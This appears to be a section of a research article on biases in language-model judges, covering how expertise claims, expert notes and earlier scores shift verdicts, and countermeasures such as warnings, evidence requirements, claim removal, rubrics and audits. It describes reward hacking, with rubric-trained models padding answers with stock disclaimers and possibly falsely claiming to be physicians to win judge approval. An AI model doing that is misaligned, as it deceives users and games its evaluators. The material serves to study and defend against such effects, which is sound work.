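Training on medical rubrics can also push a model in the opposite direction, toward disclaimers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight depended on whether answers included certain statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can supply with a stock sentence. A model that learns to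 tell every user to see a doctor may claim to be one less often, though the survey gives no figures on this.

A count of expertise claims would be most useful in health training. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' detailed rubrics into 29 general criteria and used a model judge's scores on them as the reward, with the same kind of penalty as in the derivation above. They evaluated the trained models on rubrics written by people, which measure the quality of the advice but not how often a model presents itself as a clinician. Wang and colleagues also trained on health questions, but their analysis of self-praising answers covers only science. In both projects, searching the answers from before and after training for phrases such as "as a physician" would show whether the claims had become more common. Regrading the answers with those phrases removed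 would show whether the judge had been rewarding them.

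## Ways to reduce the effect and how well they work

The easiest countermeasure is to tell the judge in its instructions to disregard who wrote or approved an answer. Evaluators can also require evidence for each verdict, delete the claim before grading, or write stricter criteria. Researchers have tested some of these measures on expert endorsements, comments about a programmer and records of earlier scores, but none of the results below comes from a claim such as "as a physician". The results show how well these measures tend to work in the settings tested, and the measures could work better or worse on expertise claims.

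### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. On flawed solutions from the MATH benchmark, the instruction weakened appeals to pity and claims that the judge had approved similar work before. It did not work against reminders of the author's effort or of the judge's commitment to logic. The expert endorsement had raised this judge's scores on MATH by only 0.06 points out of 5, so it is a poor test of the instruction.

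Brown and colleagues, who started with a larger effect, warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and told it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With the warning, an expert's opposing note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. In about a third of such corrections across their four judges, the note had prompted a useful check that the judge had previously skipped, so the warning probably reduced some useful checking as well as deference.

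Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the expert is right. Suppose the judge alone is right 75% of the time, the expert is right with probability $p$ whatever the judge thinks, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing. The notes then change the judge's accuracy by

$$0.25 \times 0.30\,p - 0.75 \times 0.18\,(1-p) \quad \text{without the warning,}$$
$$0.25 \times 0.12\,p - 0.75 \times 0.05\,(1-p) \quad \text{with it.}$$

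The warning is the better choice if $p$ is below about 0.68. If an expert is right 90% of the time, the notes would add 5.4 points of accuracy without the warning and only 2.3 with it. That loss matters when a reviewer has studied the work, but an unverified claim of expertise, which anyone can type, is unlikely to be as reliable.

The reduction in harmful flips may also be smaller in practice. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, and they call their figures an optimistic bound.

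### Why one study found that a warning failed

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Its judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave the score that an earlier judge had supposedly awarded. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information. It still lowered the average scores of seven of the eight judges, by up to 0.71 points.

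They then tried two countermeasures on GPT-4.1 with one of the texts, a summary. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision details, and the other was an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step.

| Instructions | Mean score, no earlier score shown | Mean score, earlier score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
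| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

With the warning, the score that GPT-4.1 gave after seeing the earlier one rose from 3.82 to 4.04. But the other score rose slightly more, so the gap did not shrink. Comparing 4.04 with the standard judge's 4.25 would have wrongly suggested that the warning cut the effect in half. Tests of a countermeasure therefore have to apply it in both conditions.

Under the standard instructions, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the grade, but including one still lowered it. Perhaps GPT-4.1 took the word "revision" as a sign that an earlier version had failed. A warning about credentials might similarly stop a judge from favouring a consultant over a student, but any mention of the author might still affect the grade.

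On a different task, the same kind of warning worked. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages from a compliance system into three categories. When the prompt included a randomly chosen wrong label, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there. The label still changed seven of the 163 correct verdicts to the wrong category, but this was offset by incorrect verdicts that became correct.

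The warnings helped when the judge had to choose a category, as in the test on Sonnet 4.6, but failed when GPT-4.1 scored one summary on a scale. This may be because a judge can check a category against its definition but has no definition to settle whether a decent summary deserves 4.0 or 4.5. However, a single summary is weak evidence for a general rule about scores.

Step-by-step reasoning looks less promising. It enlarged the shift on the summary, and Hwang and colleagues found that it tended to strengthen the effect of persuasion because the judge used the persuasive sentences in its justification. It also used 18% more tokens (the word fragments developers pay for), while the warning used 6% more. Both tests used judges that reason at length only when instructed to, so the result may not apply to newer models that always do.

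Judges can also be warned about the reliability of a source. Shah and colleagues told judges that the official record of internet standards was incomplete and might omit replacements. Of 24 answers that cited a standard the record wrongly listed as in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 22 with the warning and 1 without it, and GPT-5.5 caught 23 with it and 9 without it. Gemma 4 26B improved only from 0 to 5, fewer than the 13 it caught when it had no record at all.

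The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record rather than weigh it. When GPT-5.5 relied on the record, it raised no false alarms about 48 older standards that were still valid. With the warning, it raised 8, the same number as with no record.

Another change to the prompt gave judges the option to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used this option on 14 of the 24 faulty answers, nearly all of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges used it on three at most. A grading form could include a similar option for answers that rest on the author's authority, but an evaluator would have to check that the judge uses it.

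### Demanding evidence

Brown and colleagues compared the warning with three more elaborate countermeasures, again on Sonnet 4.6. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that the judge is right 75% of the time without a note and that every note opposes the judge's verdict.

| Countermeasure | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
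| None | 18% | 30% | −6 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −1 |
| Learned checking skill | 8% | 13% | −3 |
| Second pass over failing verdicts | 16% | 29% | −5 |
| Evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% | −7 |

One countermeasure required the judge to work out what the task required, cite something it had observed as evidence for each requirement, and pass the work only if every requirement had support. This barely reduced the harm and removed over a third of the corrections, so the judge did slightly worse than with no countermeasure.

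One of the paper's examples suggests why, although the judge in it was not using this checklist. An agent had to edit a large file using three "distinct, non-empty" macros (short recorded sequences of commands). It did so, and the result matched the expected file exactly. A judge given a note reporting failure confirmed all this, but speculated about what the earlier reviewer had objected to and decided that the macros should also have been *meaningful*. It lowered its completeness score from 100 to 88. A judge that writes its own requirements can add one that fits the note and then cite good evidence that the work doesn't meet it.

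The second pass reviewed each failing verdict without tools and overturned it if it cited no specific failure. This would not address the main danger of expertise claims, which is that a credential helps a bad answer pass, because the second pass never reviews passing verdicts. An evaluator worried about such claims would need to review those.

The learned skill was a short guide that the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs. Its instructions were to verify rather than trust, match each requirement to evidence and follow the task's literal wording. It worked fairly well, but less well than the one-line warning, and it took more effort.

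For code, the judge can write tests. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the task description, then use them to assess a Python program. This eliminated the effect of comments attributing the program to a beginner, which had lowered the share of programs it accepted by 4.0 percentage points. The comment "correct code" raised acceptance by 7.4 points instead of 10.1. The effect of comments attributing the program to an expert barely changed, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

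This method lowered the judge's accuracy on programs without comments from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge reasoned through its tests without running the program. Running the tests would be much safer, because comments can't change what a program prints.

### Removing the claim before grading

A judge can't react to a claim that it never sees. Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant information the direct safeguard, although they did not test it as a countermeasure. For an author label, the evaluator only has to leave the label out of the prompt. An expertise claim is part of the answer, so someone has to edit the answer:

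1. A second model marks every passage in which the author describes his own qualifications or experience.
2. A program deletes only the marked words. The model should not rewrite the answer, because it might correct an error or improve the style.
3. A person, or another model, compares the two versions and restores anything that contributed to the advice.
4. The judge grades the edited version, and the evaluator keeps the original.

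The third step is the hardest because some statements about the author also contain useful information. Deleting "As a physician" usually loses nothing, but "As a physician, I have seen two patients bleed on this combination" includes a reason to avoid the combination, and "As an English solicitor" indicates which country's law applies. Deleting a statement of inexperience may also remove useful safety advice, as in "I'm not a doctor, so ask your pharmacist before taking both".

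When the author is an AI system, the claimed credential is false, and removing it also hides that fault from the judge, though the user will still read it. The evaluator could have the judge grade the medical advice in the edited version and check the original separately for false statements. Editing will still leave some traces of expertise, such as a professional style.

An expert's opinion of the answer may be valuable, and the evaluator can keep it without showing it to the judge. Results from Shah and colleagues give a rough estimate of the benefit. Their faulty record was right about 24 outdated standards and wrong about another 24. With that record in its prompt, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 bad citations. A simple program that looked up each standard in the record would have caught the first 24, and Gemini had caught 23 of the others without the record, so using the two separately would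 have caught 47. For Claude Opus 4.5, separating them would have raised the total from 33 to 41.

Without the record, the judges also raised more false alarms. Gemini wrongly objected to 6 of 48 valid standards and Claude to 9. Still, the same arrangement could work for expert reviews. The judge would grade the answer without seeing the expert's verdict, and a person would look at the cases where the judge and the expert disagree.

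### Specific criteria and reference answers

A reference answer or a specific rubric item, such as the one about serious bleeding, should reduce the effect because it leaves the judge less to decide. The evidence is indirect. When Shah and colleagues gave their judges a correct record to compare against, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, compared with 31 to 46 when they had only the documents. But the same judges missed most of the errors when the record was wrong, and a reference answer that omitted bleeding could cause similar mistakes. Judges also don't always follow a reference. Shah and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

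None of these experiments varied a credential. Moon and colleagues graded programs without a reference and left open whether a reference would reduce the effect of the programs' comments. A direct test would have the same judge grade answers with and without a reference, and with and without a claim of expertise.

A rubric also needs to cover borderline cases. In one of the web research tasks from Brown and colleagues, an agent had to identify five musical instruments in a museum's collection. The agent called one a huqin, a family of Chinese fiddles, while the museum's catalogue listed it as an erhu, a member of that family. The judge accepted this answer when it had no note. When it had a note reporting failure, the judge found the same facts and used the same rubric, but ruled that the agent had not identified the instrument correctly. The case was already close, since one of the judge's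 three runs without a note had also failed the work. Specifying in the rubric whether the family name was enough would have made the note less likely to change the verdict.

An expert has to write a rubric for each question, and no rubric covers every possible mistake. Rubrics are therefore more practical for a fixed test set than for live conversations, where nobody knows the questions in advance.

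### Marking down false credentials

When the author is an AI system, the evaluator can go further and treat "as a physician" as an error, because the statement is false and may lead a patient to trust the advice more. In the earlier example with eight equally weighted criteria, the claim added 0.05 to the total by making the answer sound more professional. Deducting 0.1 for the claim would turn that gain into a loss, so training would make the claim rarer.

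The deduction for false claims of expertise should be smaller than the penalty for dangerous advice. Otherwise, a correct answer with a false credential could score lower than a wrong answer without one. The rubric should also check for these claims in a separate item, such as "Does the AI system claim a human qualification or personal experience?" If the judge instead lowers its general impression of the response, it may start rating correct advice as less reliable.

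Some uses of the phrase are legitimate, such as when a physician asks the system to draft a letter in her name or a user asks for a scene in which a doctor speaks. A trained model may also replace the phrases on the list with "in my clinic" or "we usually see."

A penalty for claiming expertise is mostly unjustified when the author is human. The claim may be true and may help the reader, and a deduction would punish a physician for disclosing her profession. Many collections of answers mix human and AI writing, or contain AI drafts that a professional has corrected. If the evaluator doesn't know who wrote an answer, the judge would have to infer authorship from style and would sometimes mistake a human's answer for an AI's. It's safer to apply the deduction only to answers known to come from an AI system and to check human credentials outside the grading process.

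### Auditing a judge

Because the effect varies so much between judges and subjects, an evaluator has to measure it on the judge and the kind of answer that she will actually use. The following procedure needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Collect answers of the kind the judge will grade, both right and wrong, with the correct verdict where there is one.
2. Prepare three versions of each: plain, with the expertise claim, and with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place.
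3. Grade each version three times, always in a new conversation so that the judge can't see its earlier scores, and use the majority verdict or the average score.
4. If the judge compares pairs, put the claim on one answer and the neutral sentence on the other, then swap them. Run both arrangements with the answers in both orders.
5. Count upward and downward changes separately, and keep right and wrong answers apart.

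The main result is the difference between the version with the claim and the neutral version. Comparing the neutral version with the plain one shows the effect of adding any sentence. Grading the neutral version three more times shows how many majority verdicts change by chance. To test a countermeasure, the evaluator repeats the procedure with the countermeasure applied to every version and checks whether the judge's ordinary accuracy has fallen.

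The number of answers needed depends on the share of verdicts that differ between the two versions, $c$, and on the net change, $d$, which is the share that rise minus the share that fall. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{c} + 0.84\sqrt{c-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

If 10% of verdicts differ and the net change is 5 points, then $c = 0.10$ and $d = 0.05$, and the formula gives about 310 answers, each graded in both versions. About 31 verdicts would change, 23 in one direction and 8 in the other. If the claim had no net effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Shah and colleagues used for their comparisons.

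| Net change | If 10% of verdicts differ | If 20% of verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 answers | 3,920 answers |
| 5 points | 310 answers | 630 answers |
| 10 points | 76 answers | 155 answers |

A test with 100 questions, a common size in the experiments on credentials, can reliably detect only changes of around 10 points or more. Drawing separate conclusions about right and wrong answers requires a full-sized sample of each. With 310 answers, three versions of each and three runs, the judge has to produce about 2,800 grades.

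Testing many judges and several wordings makes a chance finding more likely. In the experiment on internet standards, a warning changed eight of Claude's verdicts, all for the better, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But this was one of twelve such tests, and the result was not significant after correcting for that number. An evaluator should choose one main comparison before seeing any results.

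Grading the same answers repeatedly can't replace grading more answers, because repeated runs show precisely how a judge treats one answer about warfarin but can't show how it will treat an answer to another question. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 gradings of only 20 texts, and they calculated their margins of error from the variation between texts.
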